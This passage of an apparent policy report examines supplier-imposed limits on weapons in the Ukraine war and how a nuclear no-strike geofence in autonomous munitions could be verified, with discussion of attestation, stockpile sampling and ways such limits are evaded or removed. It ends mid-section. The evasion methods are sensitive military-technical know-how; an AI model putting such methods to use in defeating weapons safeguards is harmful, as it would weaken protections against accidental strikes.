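Accounts of who ordered the October limit conflict. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026) cites sources for the claim in its title. The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk gave the order himself, according to The Brussels Times' *Ukraine still reports issues with Starshield, despite Trump announcing restoration of access*. Musk said that the American military and ultimately the president decide Starshield's limits. President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, denied ordering this one, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says Starshield Is “Back” in Ukraine After Reported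 Service Limits* (2026). The first two accounts could both be true if the White House asked for the limit and Musk told his engineers to impose it. Trump's and Hegseth's denials are hard to reconcile with Musk's statement.

The limit lasted about ten days. Trump reportedly phoned Musk and urged him to remove it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Musk lifts speed restrictions on Starlink in Ukraine*. Trump announced on 22 October that service was back, but Ukrainian officials still saw dropouts the next morning. Ukraine's defence ministry confirmed that the limit had been lifted only on 24 October, according to Ravid's *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* (2026).

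In November President Zelensky said that the same limit had returned over the front and the occupied territories. A Ukrainian official said in Fakti.bg's *Ukraine* that it affected about 10 per cent of missions on the first day, half on the second and all on the third. SpaceX publicly replied, "This is false. There has been no change", and told Kyiv that the cause was technical. A steady spread over three days fits a staged software change better than random faults, but Ukraine has published no data that would let outsiders check.

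This limit also hampered Ukraine's defence. Ukraine usually shoots down Russian strike drones over occupied land, and its interceptors need to fly faster than 161 km/h to catch the jet-powered ones. If the limit was meant to stop the attacks on Russian oil refineries that Washington was pressing Kyiv to end, it affected the wrong drones, because the ones used in those attacks did not rely on Starlink.

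Zelensky objected to the boundary as well as the speed. SpaceX already refused service inside Russia, and he argued in Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky says Starshield restrictions give Russia more room to attack* that extending restrictions to the occupied territories partly recognised them as not Ukrainian. A supplier that draws a zone along a front line implies a position on the border, even if unintentionally. A recipient might more easily accept a small circle around a command post, in part because it implies no such position.

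Moscow had complained about commercial satellites from the first year of the war, and in September 2022 it told the United Nations that such "quasi-civilian infrastructure" might become a legitimate target for retaliation. Russian state media did not treat the October 2026 limit as a concession. Sputnik's *Starshield Restrictions Disrupt Ukrainian Drone Strikes as Musk Points to Pentagon* (2026) highlighted the cancelled strikes and Musk's remark, and filed the story under "proxy war". That fits Russia's claim that Washington runs Ukraine's campaign. If the United States can stop Ukrainian strikes overnight, Russian officials can argue that it has approved every strike it did not stop.

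### Launchers altered to refuse a missile

The United States sent Ukraine its first HIMARS, truck-mounted rocket launchers, in June 2022. Shortly before, President Biden had said he would not send rocket systems that could strike into Russia, according to Task & Purpose. The launchers came with rockets that fly about 80 kilometres. That December, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had secretly altered all 20 launchers so that they could not fire ATACMS, a much longer-ranged missile built for the same launcher. American officials said the change was meant to reduce the risk of a wider war, according to LB.ua's *US modifies HIMARS provided to Ukraine* (2022).

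The Pentagon declined to say whether it had altered the launchers or whether such a change was possible, so the evidence comes from anonymous officials. It is unclear from the accounts whether the change was to hardware or software. The United States was not supplying Ukraine with ATACMS at the time, but DW noted that the alteration would also have prevented the launchers from firing any that Ukraine bought from another country.

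A military that is blocked from firing one long-range missile may still be able to hit distant targets with other weapons. The War Zone's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can't Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles* noted that HIMARS could also fire a new glide bomb with a range of about 150 kilometres, and that Ukraine was reportedly looking for long-range weapons that Washington did not control.

Russia's foreign ministry had warned in September 2022 that supplying longer-range missiles would cross a "red line" and make the United States a party to the war. The alteration addressed that concern, but the Pentagon kept it secret, so the alteration could not reassure Moscow unless someone told Russia privately. No one has publicly reported that this happened. Russia seems to have learned of the alteration from a newspaper that cited officials Russia had no reason to trust, a problem that any secret national rule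 could face.

The limit held for about sixteen months, until October 2023, when Ukraine fired its first ATACMS, a version with a range of roughly 160 kilometres. Washington has not explained how the launchers became able to fire them. According to Liang, Ukraine first used the 300-kilometre version on 17 April 2024, against an airfield in occupied Crimea.

### Permission to strike inside Russia

After Ukraine received long-range missiles, the limits on their use relied mostly on promises. In May 2023, Britain supplied the Storm Shadow, an air-launched cruise missile with a range of up to 250 kilometres. CNN reported at the time that Kyiv had assured London it would fire the missile only at targets on Ukrainian territory, which both governments understood to include Crimea. Washington attached a similar condition to the weapons it supplied.

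The Biden administration loosened that condition twice. In late May 2024, days after the drone attacks on the radars at Armavir and Orsk, it let Ukraine fire American weapons other than ATACMS at Russian units attacking from just across the border. In November, after North Korean troops had joined the fighting in Russia's Kursk region, it allowed ATACMS strikes inside Russia. Newspapers reported the decision on 17 November, and a White House spokesman confirmed it on 25 November, after Ukraine had fired ATACMS at an arsenal in the Bryansk region and Storm Shadows at Kursk.

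Putin said in September 2024 that letting Ukraine fire Western long-range missiles into Russia would put NATO countries at war with Russia. He argued that Ukraine could not aim the missiles without Western satellites and that only NATO personnel could program their flights. On 19 November he approved the revised nuclear doctrine, and two days later Russia fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, with non-nuclear warheads at the city of Dnipro. Putin called the launch a response to Ukraine's strikes with Western missiles, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons.

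The next restriction was an approval process. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had for months been blocking ATACMS strikes inside Russia under a review that Elbridge Colby designed, with Hegseth making the final decision. The review also covered Storm Shadow, because the British missile relied on American targeting data. In October the newspaper reported that the authority to approve strikes had passed to the top American general in Europe and that Ukraine had then hit a chemical plant in Bryansk with Storm Shadows. Trump called that report false and said the United States had nothing to do with those missiles. In November Ukraine announced that it had again struck targets inside Russia with ATACMS.

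Britain gave Ukraine Storm Shadow missiles, but a third government could withhold the data they needed. An officer checking whether a site is off limits to a weapon may therefore have to ask every government whose data or parts the weapon uses.

### The Taurus debate

Germany considered building a limit into the Taurus cruise missile, which has a range of about 500 kilometres, flies 35 metres above the ground and penetrates bunkers. The Kyiv Independent notes that its makers designed it for buried targets such as command posts. Of the weapons in this debate, it comes closest to the kind a nuclear no-strike list would have to restrain.

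In August 2023 Der Spiegel reported that the German government was talking to the manufacturer of the Taurus cruise missile about changing its target programming so that it could not strike Russian territory. Germany never sent the missile, so it is unknown whether the change would have worked or how long it would have withstood attempts by Ukrainian engineers to remove it. Such a limit amounts to one very large geofence around Russia.

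DW's *Scholz defends refusal to send Taurus missiles to Ukraine* (2024) reports that Chancellor Olaf Scholz defended his refusal in February 2024 by citing the missile's range and the likely need for German troops to help Ukraine operate it. The next month, according to DW's *Germany's Scholz faces Bundestag questions over Taurus* (2024), he told parliament that it would be irresponsible to supply the missile without German soldiers taking part, even if they planned the missions from Germany, but also said "We trust Ukraine". Mykhailo Samus, a Ukrainian analyst, told Euromaidan Press (2024) that Scholz personally did not want to supply a weapon that would destroy the Kerch bridge between Russia and Crimea.

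Scholz's two reasons conflict. German soldiers could have made sure the missile never flew at a forbidden target, but their presence would have made Germany look like a participant. A limit stored in the missile would have needed fewer Germans, but Berlin would have had to trust that nobody could remove it.

In March 2024 Russian media published a recording of German air force officers discussing whether the Taurus missile could destroy the Kerch bridge and how Ukraine might get target data without direct German involvement. Germany confirmed that the recording was authentic. Russian officials presented it as proof that Germany was preparing to attack Russia, though the officers were discussing options and the chancellor had not yet made a decision. The recording would have made any technical limit that Germany later announced harder to believe.

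Scholz's successor, Friedrich Merz, said in May 2025 that there were no longer any range restrictions on weapons sent to Ukraine. Großwald's *Germany Lifts Strike Limits* read this as a sign that delivery of the Taurus missile was imminent, but Ukraine had not received any when Merz lifted the limits.

### DJI's flight restrictions

The Chinese company DJI, which makes most of the world's small civilian drones, has the longest record of storing geofences in its devices. From 2013 it programmed its drones not to fly near airports and some other sensitive places. Owners with a verified account could unlock some zones themselves.

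In 2017 press reports described a new DJI no-fly zone over much of Iraq and Syria, where the Islamic State group was dropping grenades from small drones. In March 2022 Fedorov asked DJI to stop Russian forces from using its drones in Ukraine. The company answered that it could geofence the country if the government formally requested it, but that the fence would apply to every DJI drone there, including Ukraine's. In April DJI suspended business in both countries, but both armies kept buying its drones through intermediaries.

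Soldiers soon removed the built-in limits. Hobbyists had been selling ways around them since at least 2017, and during the war programmers spread altered software that removed the flight restrictions and hid the operator's position. DJI could not reach a drone that a soldier kept offline. Soldiers had physical control of the drones and a strong motive to remove the limits, since a front-line drone that will not take off near an airfield can get people killed.

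DJI then gave up most of the policy. In January 2025 it replaced its no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, a year after making a similar change in several European countries. It said the operator bears final responsibility. Its former head of policy criticised the decision, which came days after a small drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. No law had required the zones, so the company could end them with a software update.

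There is no sign that Russia saw DJI's limits as a form of protection. Its own troops were among the people removing them.

### The mechanisms compared

The table lists the cases. "Service" means the supplier controls the limit remotely, and "device" means the limit is built into the equipment.

| Limit | Who set it | Mechanism | How long it held | How it changed or failed | What Russia appeared to believe |
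|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink near Crimea, 2022 | SpaceX; timing disputed | Service | Since September 2022 at the latest; end unclear | Ukraine later used Starlink on sea drones | Its ambassador reportedly threatened a nuclear response to the planned attack |
| Starlink near Kherson, 2022 | Musk, say anonymous sources; SpaceX disputes it | Service | Hours or days | Coverage returned | No known reaction to the cut |
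| Drone use of Starlink, 2023 | SpaceX, confirmed | Service, details secret | Unclear | Ukraine put terminals on attack drones | Commercial satellites could be targets |
| Speed limit and whitelist, February 2026 | SpaceX and Ukraine, confirmed | Service | Speed limit was a stopgap; whitelist took over | Russian units turned to radio and other links | A military loss |
| Starshield speed limit, October and November 2026 | Disputed | Service | About ten days, then reported again | Lifted after Trump's reported call to Musk | Evidence of American control, in state media |
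| Altered HIMARS | Pentagon, say anonymous officials | Device | About sixteen months | Washington supplied ATACMS | Kept warning about longer-range missiles |
| ATACMS and Storm Shadow inside Russia | United States and Britain | Promise, approval, targeting data | Until November 2024, then by review | Washington changed the rules several times | NATO personnel were aiming the missiles |
| Taurus | Germany | Refusal; device limit discussed | No delivery by the time range limits ended in 2025 | Merz dropped the range limits | Germany was preparing to take part |
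| DJI flight zones | DJI | Device | From 2013; dropped in the US in 2025 | Users removed them; DJI switched to warnings | No sign that it relied on them |

Limits enforced through a live service were the hardest for the recipient to evade, but they work only on weapons that need the service. Had SpaceX turned off its cells around an early-warning radar, a remotely steered drone would have lost contact with its operator, while an autonomous one would have flown on. Cutting the link can also make things worse, because the drone may keep moving towards the radar after the only person who could turn it away has lost contact with it. Such cutoffs also give armies another reason to buy weapons that don't need a link. For autonomous weapons, a service is useful mainly for delivering the signed, expiring lists described earlier.

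When a limit is stored in the device, the supplier cannot drop it overnight for every weapon in the field, which is an advantage if an adversary is to rely on it. But the recipient has the equipment and the time to work around the limit. The limit on the altered launchers lasted longer than DJI's zones, probably because Ukraine had few launchers and no missiles for them to fire, while drones were plentiful and any unit could experiment on one. A monitor wired into the arming circuit would be harder to defeat than DJI's software, though Ukraine's engineers have been more ingenious than most workshops a designer would plan for.

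One person or ally could tighten or loosen several of these limits overnight. To keep a promise to spare an adversary's command posts, a state cannot rely on a company that might withdraw its service during a quarrel with the president, or on an ally's approval process that moves from one official to another. Radoslaw Sikorski, the foreign minister of Poland, which had bought about half of Ukraine's terminals, said in 2025 that a country at war wants duplicated systems. A recipient with an unreliable supplier would sensibly find a second one, which may not apply the same limit.

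Ukraine has built its own long-range weapons. Its drones have reached Orsk, far beyond the range of any ATACMS, hit refineries through links that SpaceX does not control, and attacked Russian bombers using Russia's own mobile phone networks. No supplier's limit applied to any of these attacks. A country under bombardment would want long-range weapons in any case, but each refusal by a supplier strengthened the argument for paying for them.

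No one can tell whether the limits prevented escalation. Russia did not use nuclear weapons while they were strict or after suppliers relaxed them. Supporters of the caution can argue that loosening the limits in stages gave Moscow time to adjust. Critics can argue that Russia was never going to carry out its threats and that the delay harmed Ukraine. Both explanations fit these events, so the war is poor evidence for either side.

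A nuclear no-strike list would restrict a recipient much less than these limits did. A list of 400 sites, each closing about 6 square kilometres to attack, would cover 2,400 square kilometres, or roughly one part in 7,000 of Russia. The ban on strikes inside Russia covered the whole country, including the airfields from which bombers took off to attack Ukraine. Soldiers would therefore have far less reason to remove the list from their weapons. But the Armavir attack shows that a recipient may still want to hit a site that would be on the list, and with a weapon of its own. Washington objected after that strike. A supplier has more influence before it delivers the next consignment, when it can ask the recipient to load the same list into the weapons the recipient builds.

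## Convincing an adversary that the limit is real

Russia seems to have learned of the Pentagon's altered rocket launchers from a newspaper. A government that wanted Moscow to rely on a no-strike limit would have to give it better evidence than that. If the United States fitted every loitering munition it owns with the monitor described earlier, loaded the no-strike list and announced both, Russian officers still could not open the munitions to check, and they would know that a technician could load different software in minutes.

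Most work on verifying autonomous weapons deals with the claim that a weapon has no autonomous mode. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, judged that proving this in software is "virtually impossible". A no-strike limit is easier to prove in one respect, because the owner has to show that something is present, a small monitor that keeps the warhead unarmed near listed sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) breaks verification down into separate claims that an inspector can check. For a geofence, an adversary would need to believe that the monitor works, that nothing else in the weapon can arm the warhead, that every weapon has a monitor, that the list covers the right sites, and that nobody changes any of this later. A sealed declaration could help with the claim about the list, but the other claims concern the weapons.

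### What an outsider can see

According to CNAS, a rival can often see whether an uncrewed craft carries weapons, where it is, how fast it is moving, how it behaves around other craft, and what markings and lights it has. The rival can also compare the craft's broadcast identification signals with its own radar tracks. It cannot readily tell whether the craft is autonomous or remotely controlled, how its software will respond in an emergency, who owns it, or how its owner would react to losing it. CNAS advises governments to base agreements on facts that rivals can check, because states that distrust each other will suspect violations of terms they cannot check, even if none occur.

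A nuclear no-strike limit depends mostly on facts that a rival cannot check. A painted symbol meaning "this drone carries a geofence" would be easy to see, but a cheating state could paint it on a drone without one. Position and movement are more useful evidence, but in wartime a munition will not broadcast its position, and its owner will try to keep it off enemy radar.

### Reading the code

The most direct check is to let the adversary's engineers read the software. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) thinks armed forces would find this much too intrusive, and points out that the owner could upload a modified version soon after the inspectors left. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) writes that even a weapon's own engineers cannot fully decipher the parts that come from machine learning.

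Mittelsteadt proposes that designers divide the weapon into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay closed and which inspectors assume could contain anything. A short program, the checkpoint, would control every command that enters a verification zone. In a loitering munition, the arming circuit would be the verification zone and the monitor would be the checkpoint. Inspectors would read the monitor's code and trace the wiring to confirm that no other path leads to the warhead. They would not need to see the target library or the recognition model.

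The monitor's inputs are a weak point. If the closed navigation software gave the monitor a position 20 kilometres from the munition's true one, even a correctly working monitor would permit an attack on a listed radar. The monitor's separate position sensors therefore have to be inside the open zone too, which means showing inspectors how the weapon copes with jamming. Mittelsteadt also concedes that many existing systems are too interconnected to divide in this way, so the zones would have to be introduced in new designs.

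Inspectors would also have to decide which drones need the limit, since an owner could exempt some by calling them remotely controlled. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, considers the absence of a specialised AI chip strong evidence that a drone cannot act autonomously. Mittelsteadt is more cautious because ordinary processors may be enough for small drones. His caution is justified here, since a munition that homes on radar signals needs no AI. An agreement should cover every drone that could attack without an operator, whatever its owner says about its use.

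### Attestation and sealed hardware

Attestation, the technical proof that a device is running a stated program, is meant to catch changes made after an inspection. Inspectors who have read the monitor's code compute its hash. On a later visit they send the weapon a random number, and a sealed chip hashes the installed program together with that number and signs the result with a secret key. The inspectors compute the same hash and compare the results. The random number prevents the weapon from replaying an old answer. Mittelsteadt also imagines a device that would periodically hash the code and broadcast the result, and another that would detect changes in the faint radiation from electronics running a program.

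A matching answer shows which program the chip hashed, but the weapon's owner probably built the chip. The owner could store the approved program in the memory the chip checks and run a different one. Someone who extracted the secret key could produce correct answers on a laptop. Attestation also works much better in a depot than in flight, where a transmission would reveal the munition's position and might be jammed.

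Continuous checks could cause alarm. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a routine software update on the eve of a conflict could trigger an alert that other states take as a violation. This is a particular risk for no-strike lists, because crews should load the latest list shortly before launch. If the attestation covered the list, Russia could receive hundreds of alerts from American depots just because staff added a newly discovered command post. The hash should therefore cover only the monitor's program, and the weapon should report its list's version number separately.

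The other way to deal with later changes is to make them difficult. Lamberth and Scharre suggest putting the required code into read-only memory or a purpose-built chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses hardware that proves compliance and also enforces the rule by physically blocking violations. The owner of a munition could still replace the whole circuit board, but that takes much longer than loading new software, and a broken seal would reveal it at the next inspection.

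### Sampling a stockpile

Inspectors cannot open every weapon, but they can choose some at random. Suppose the United States declares a stockpile of 10,000 munitions and 5 per cent of them lack the limit. The chance that 60 randomly chosen munitions all have it is

0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046,

so the inspectors would find at least one without it about 95 per cent of the time. The table shows how quickly this protection weakens when fewer munitions lack the limit.

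| Munitions without the limit, out of 10,000 | Chance that inspecting 60 finds at least one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | About 60 |
| 100 | 45% | About 290 |
| 20 | 11% | About 1,400 |
| 12 | 7% | About 2,200 |

Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator whom Mittelsteadt quotes, said that effective verification should detect any "militarily significant" violation in time to respond. A dozen munitions might be enough to damage several warning radars, so 60 inspections are far too few by that standard. But a government that wanted to attack those radars would have little need to cheat, because a limit on autonomous weapons does not restrict its missiles or crewed aircraft. Sampling is much better at finding neglect, such as a brigade that has disabled its monitors because they kept blocking attacks, and neglect is more likely than cheating to cause an accidental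 strike.

The result holds only until someone changes the software. If reloading it takes ten minutes per munition, 100 technicians could change all 10,000 munitions in about 17 hours. If the monitor is on a sealed board that takes two hours to replace, the same team would need more than eight days of round-the-clock work. One technician could still alter a dozen munitions in 24 hours.

A geofence would be harder to verify than the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, describe how thirty American inspectors lived beside the Votkinsk missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The banned SS-20 missile looked like the permitted SS-25 from outside, so inspectors measured neutrons to tell them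 apart. No instrument can detect a geofence from outside, and a software update could remove one after inspection, whereas it could not turn an SS-25 into an SS-20. Kallenborn also notes that Russia and Ukraine have each built more than a million drones. Watching factory gates might work for a few large plants that make long-range munitions, but not for drones in general.

In a war, the adversary would collect weapons to inspect without the owner's permission. Kallenborn points out that armies lose drones in large numbers, and that recovered ones may contain flight logs, images and code. If Russia recovered 60 American munitions with readable memories and found a working monitor in all of them, it would have some evidence that few American munitions lacked one. The sample would be biased, because a munition without a monitor is more likely to explode on its target and leave nothing to read.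 Encryption or a self-destruct function could also hide the evidence. The owner could leave the monitor's code readable but digitally sign it, so that anyone who found it could study it but the weapon would reject an altered version.

### Witnessed tests

A government could invite the adversary's officers to pick a munition from a depot, choose where on the test range to draw a protected zone, and watch the munition fly towards it under jamming. The visitors should make these choices because software can be written to comply only during tests, as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did during emissions checks.

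A successful test flight would show that the design can work and that the munition flown used it. As the earlier calculation of test numbers showed, a few flights cannot establish a low failure rate. They also provide no information about the munitions still in the depot. Witnessed tests would be most useful for convincing foreign engineers that a drone can respect a boundary under jamming. An occasional failure during these tests might even help, because the engineers would be more likely to believe a later claim that a strike had been a malfunction.

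### Records for a later inquiry

Nobody can prove in advance that a weapon lacks an autonomous mode, so Gubrud and Altmann designed a way to enforce a ban on autonomous weapons by checking afterwards that a person ordered each attack. The control station would record what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the commander. The state would keep this record. A "glass box", so called because its design would be public, would store only the time and a hash of the record. A second box on the weapon would log the moment of firing.

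An international organisation would collect the hashes during inspections. If it later questioned an attack, the state would hand over the original record, and the organisation would check that its hash matched. In Altmann's 2024 version, the organisation would choose attacks at random or in response to a challenge. It would request the records once they could no longer help the enemy, months later but probably not much more than a year.

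For an autonomous munition, the record would have to show that the limit was in place. At launch, the crew's equipment could record the search area, the no-strike list and the monitor's program, and send a hash of this record to a neutral party to keep. Position estimates and the monitor's decisions in flight would also be valuable, but the explosion would usually destroy them. Altmann suggests that weapons that destroy themselves transmit their data before attacking, but heavy jamming would often prevent this.

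If a munition then hit a Russian warning radar, the launch record could show that the crew had loaded a zone covering it. The owner could release the record at once, since Russian officers could not wait months for that evidence. This would reveal the search area of a current operation, a minor loss after such a strike. The record could not rule out that the owner had sent a different, unregistered munition to hit the radar. Altmann acknowledges that the ways to cheat still need systematic study.

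### What carries over from agreements on AI

Most recent proposals for verifying AI agreements deal with the development of large models. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, but that physical inspections of data centres can often take their place. Physical inspections work poorly for munitions. A data centre is a large building with thousands of expensive chips, while a drone's computer may cost a few hundred dollars, and seeing the computer does not reveal what rules it follows. The power-grid and chip-export data that Andersson Sundén and colleagues would use to monitor an AI treaty would also provide no information about a geofence.

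*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) makes two recommendations that carry over better. One is to develop secure, affordable ways to check hardware without revealing the owner's secrets. The other is to build an incomplete verification system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly if political leaders later want to. A munitions designer could follow this advice by putting the monitor on a separate board with its own inspection port before any agreement exists, which would cost far less than refitting thousands of finished weapons.

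*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent. This is a strong objection to claims about the software that recognises forbidden objects, because nobody can read a trained model and say how it will judge every radar. It applies much less to the geofence, an ordinary program that compares positions with the outlines of forbidden areas, because engineers can read its code and partly prove it correct. An adversary could come to trust the geofence while having little confidence in the recognition software.

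### What the inspectors would learn

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes a trade-off between transparency and security in every agreement that involves monitoring. The trade-off is severe for loitering munitions. Inspectors who saw the target library would learn which radars the munition recognises and by what features, so their army could alter those features or build decoys. If they learned how closely a signal must resemble a warning radar's to call off an attack, their army could fit its air-defence radars with transmitters that imitate one. If they knew how the munition responds to losing satellite navigation, they would know how long to jam the navigation signal.

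Letting an adversary inspect only the arming circuit keeps the target library secret. But the monitor's code still shows when the weapon will not attack, which an enemy would want to know. Mittelsteadt accepts that greater transparency also increases the risk of cyber attack. Lamberth and Scharre hope that future methods might verify a program's behaviour without revealing private information, but no army can rely on such methods yet.

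The owner should be willing to disclose the monitor's code, including its safety margins and abort rules, and keep the rest of the software secret. An enemy could work out the margins anyway by tracking enough drones. Disclosing the abort rules would help an enemy more, but the expanding exclusion zone described earlier reduces that harm, because jamming alone would not stop an attack far from a listed site.

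### Restraint that an adversary can observe

Governments can avoid much of this secrecy problem by limiting things an adversary can see. Lamberth and Scharre suggest regulating physical characteristics such as size, payload and endurance, because software cannot change them. Several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missiles, since a ban on the nuclear-armed ones alone would have been harder to check.

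A munition with fuel for 500 kilometres could not have reached the radar at Orsk, 1,800 kilometres away, whatever its software contained. Range limits protect sites deep inside a country much better than sites near a border, such as the radar near Kaliningrad. Basing limits could keep munitions far from such a site, but a country can move them closer by ship or truck, as Ukraine did when it hid drones in trucks near Russian bomber bases.

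The choice of seeker could also limit a weapon. A small antenna built for the short wavelengths of air-defence guidance radars would be poor at receiving the much longer wavelengths of a warning radar. An inspector could judge this from the antenna without reading any code, and removing the limit would mean fitting a new seeker. This kind of limit does not work for munitions that use cameras.

An adversary can also watch where drones fly. Suppose that drones with no rule against it would pass within 1.4 kilometres of a warning radar on 2 per cent of sorties. If the radar's crew tracked 150 sorties by such drones, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance that none came that close, so a crew that saw none would have some evidence of a rule. But a drone that turns away at 1.4 kilometres may first have flown straight at the radar for several minutes, which would do little to reassure the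 crew. A stand-off distance of 10 kilometres would be much easier to notice, but it would close about 314 square kilometres to the drones instead of 6. Lamberth and Scharre add that a software update can quickly change behaviour, so even a long record of keeping away is weak evidence of what the drones will do the next day.

Actions are more convincing than announcements if a government planning an attack would be reluctant to take them. A state could scrap its munitions that lack the monitor, or withdraw autonomous weapons from bases within reach of an adversary's command posts. CNAS would keep a right to suspend in its proposed American declaration, which makes the declaration easier to issue but less reassuring.

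States can build a record of restraint without any agreement. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that reciprocity was the key to compliance with the laws of war and that one side rarely showed restraint alone. A single accident can end mutual restraint. Britain and Germany initially refrained from bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off target and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler launched the Blitz. A geofence that prevents such an error may do more to preserve mutual restraint than a promise that both governments believe.

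### Sharing nuclear-weapon locks

The United States has helped an enemy make its weapons safer. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) notes that the two superpowers cooperated on nuclear safety and security even during the Cold War. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) reports that the United States shared the technology for permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation, with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of accidental or rogue launches.

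By the same reasoning, the United States could give Russia or China a design for the monitor, along with test cases. The United States would gain if fewer of their drones hit American warning radars by mistake, even if it could not check every drone. A shared design would also make verification easier, because each side's inspectors would know what to look for.

The comparison is imperfect because Moscow had its own reasons to want locks on its warheads, since no government wants a rogue officer to be able to use one. A geofence also protects its owner from accidents, but it puts useful military targets off limits. Help with safety can also encourage risk-taking. RAND says American officials decided against sharing the locks with Pakistan partly because they feared better control would lead it to keep its weapons at higher readiness. A government that trusted its geofences might likewise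 send more drones near nuclear sites.

Sharing the technology could also make the adversary's weapons more effective. A useful geofence kit would include navigation that resists spoofing, which would also help a munition hit targets that are not on the list. RAND suggests that cooperation with China on AI should focus on areas such as risk management and incident reporting. For no-strike limits, that would mean sharing test methods, list formats and failure reports while withholding the navigation software.

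Cooperation with the Soviet Union also built on earlier contacts between experts. RAND says the lack of such contacts impeded lock-sharing with China, although other circumstances tended to favour it. NTI (2026), an American nuclear security group, says strategic competition has derailed official engagement between Washington and Beijing on the subject. Experts from both countries still met near Beijing in July 2026, at a centre the two governments had opened together ten years earlier. Such talks could introduce the engineers to one another but could not authorise anyone to share a design.

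### Chinese views of verification

China has a mixed record of supporting verification. According to CNAS, which draws on work by the analyst Tong Zhao, Chinese officials and experts tend to think verification favours the stronger side. Some believe the United States misused inspections to gain an opening into Soviet society. Americans usually see verification as a way to build trust, while China tends to see trust as a condition for verification. China also prefers multilateral arrangements to bilateral ones.

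That preference matters because bilateral and multilateral treaties usually have different inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that states inspected each other under 95 per cent of the bilateral arrangements. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international body about ten times as often as bilateral ones did. An international body might be more acceptable to Beijing, but it would take longer to set up and more people would see American and Chinese weapons.

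The Chinese fear of inspections matters less if the United States is trying to reassure China about American weapons, because inspectors would be opening American munitions. Washington could publish its monitor's code and invite Chinese engineers to a test without asking for anything in return. Congress might object to a one-sided offer, and Beijing might suspect that accepting it would create pressure to reciprocate. But because China holds that trust comes first, the offer would still suit its view better than a demand for mutual inspections. If China refused, the United States would have lost some secrecy but could still keep the limit.

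### Whether an unverified limit is worth having

A limit that outsiders cannot verify still reduces its owner's mistakes, and some unverified rules last. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets, blinding lasers and weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, although those agreements have no compliance measures. Lamberth and Scharre give a reason for caution about such examples: arms control works best for weapons that are not especially valuable. Sparing a radar that only watches for nuclear missiles is a small sacrifice, comparable to giving up blinding lasers, but sparing a headquarters that also directs the enemy's army is a larger one.

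Critics can reply that an unverified limit creates false confidence. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification regime, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme after signing it. A government that believed an adversary's no-strike pledge might reveal a hidden command post or leave it undefended, and lose it if the pledge was false. If it distrusted the pledge, it might see every drone near a listed site as evidence of cheating, so the announcement could cause disputes that silence would have avoided.

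The owner's own commanders may trust the limit too much. In the earlier invented campaign, 200 munitions come near protected sites. Under heavy jamming, the recognition check alone would leave an expected 10 wrong attacks, and adding the geofence reduces that to 3. But if commanders trusted the geofence so much that they sent 2,000 munitions near the sites, the expected number would rise to 30, three times as many as if they had sent the original 200 without a geofence.

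Because an unverified limit can create false confidence, its owner should not present it as proof of anything, but that risk is a weak argument against having the limit. The owner can control most of the danger by capping the number of munitions allowed to fly near protected sites and keeping that cap unchanged after adding the geofence. It can also publish the test results, including the failures.

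## Lifting the limit, and acting when it fails

During a war, a government may decide that it has to destroy a site on its no-strike list, or one of its weapons may hit such a site by mistake. It should set the rules for both cases in peacetime, when it is not under pressure from combat losses.

### Who may suspend the limit

A government that bars only its autonomous weapons from listed sites will rarely need to suspend the limit, except to attack a site that only those weapons can reach through heavy jamming.

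A regional commander could decide to lift the limit within minutes, but has the strongest interest in lifting it and may not know what diplomats have promised. The head of government is better placed to decide, after hearing from the defence and foreign ministers. If an attack cut the leaders off from their forces, nobody could lift the limit. That is tolerable, because an officer out of touch with the government should not start an attack on another country's nuclear command.

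Leaders sometimes act on bad evidence. According to CNAS, bad weather and false radar returns in the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964 convinced Americans that North Vietnamese boats had attacked them. The attack appears never to have happened, but belief in it helped bring the United States into direct war with North Vietnam. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* (2026) relays a CNN report that a false output from an AI system nearly led American forces to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East that spring. The report relies on anonymous sources, and the headline's "war" is speculation. Still, leaders deciding whether to suspend the limit should see the original images or intercepts, from at least two independent sources, and not just a software-written summary.

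A suspension should specify the type of site, the region and the group of weapons it covers, and it should expire automatically. For example, a president might open six communications hubs to attack by 40 munitions for 48 hours. The list's keeper would sign a temporary list that omits the six hubs and works only on those munitions. After 48 hours, the munitions would not arm until crews loaded the full list again. The full list would need a new version number, because the monitor rejects any list older than the one it holds.

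### The danger of lifting it quietly

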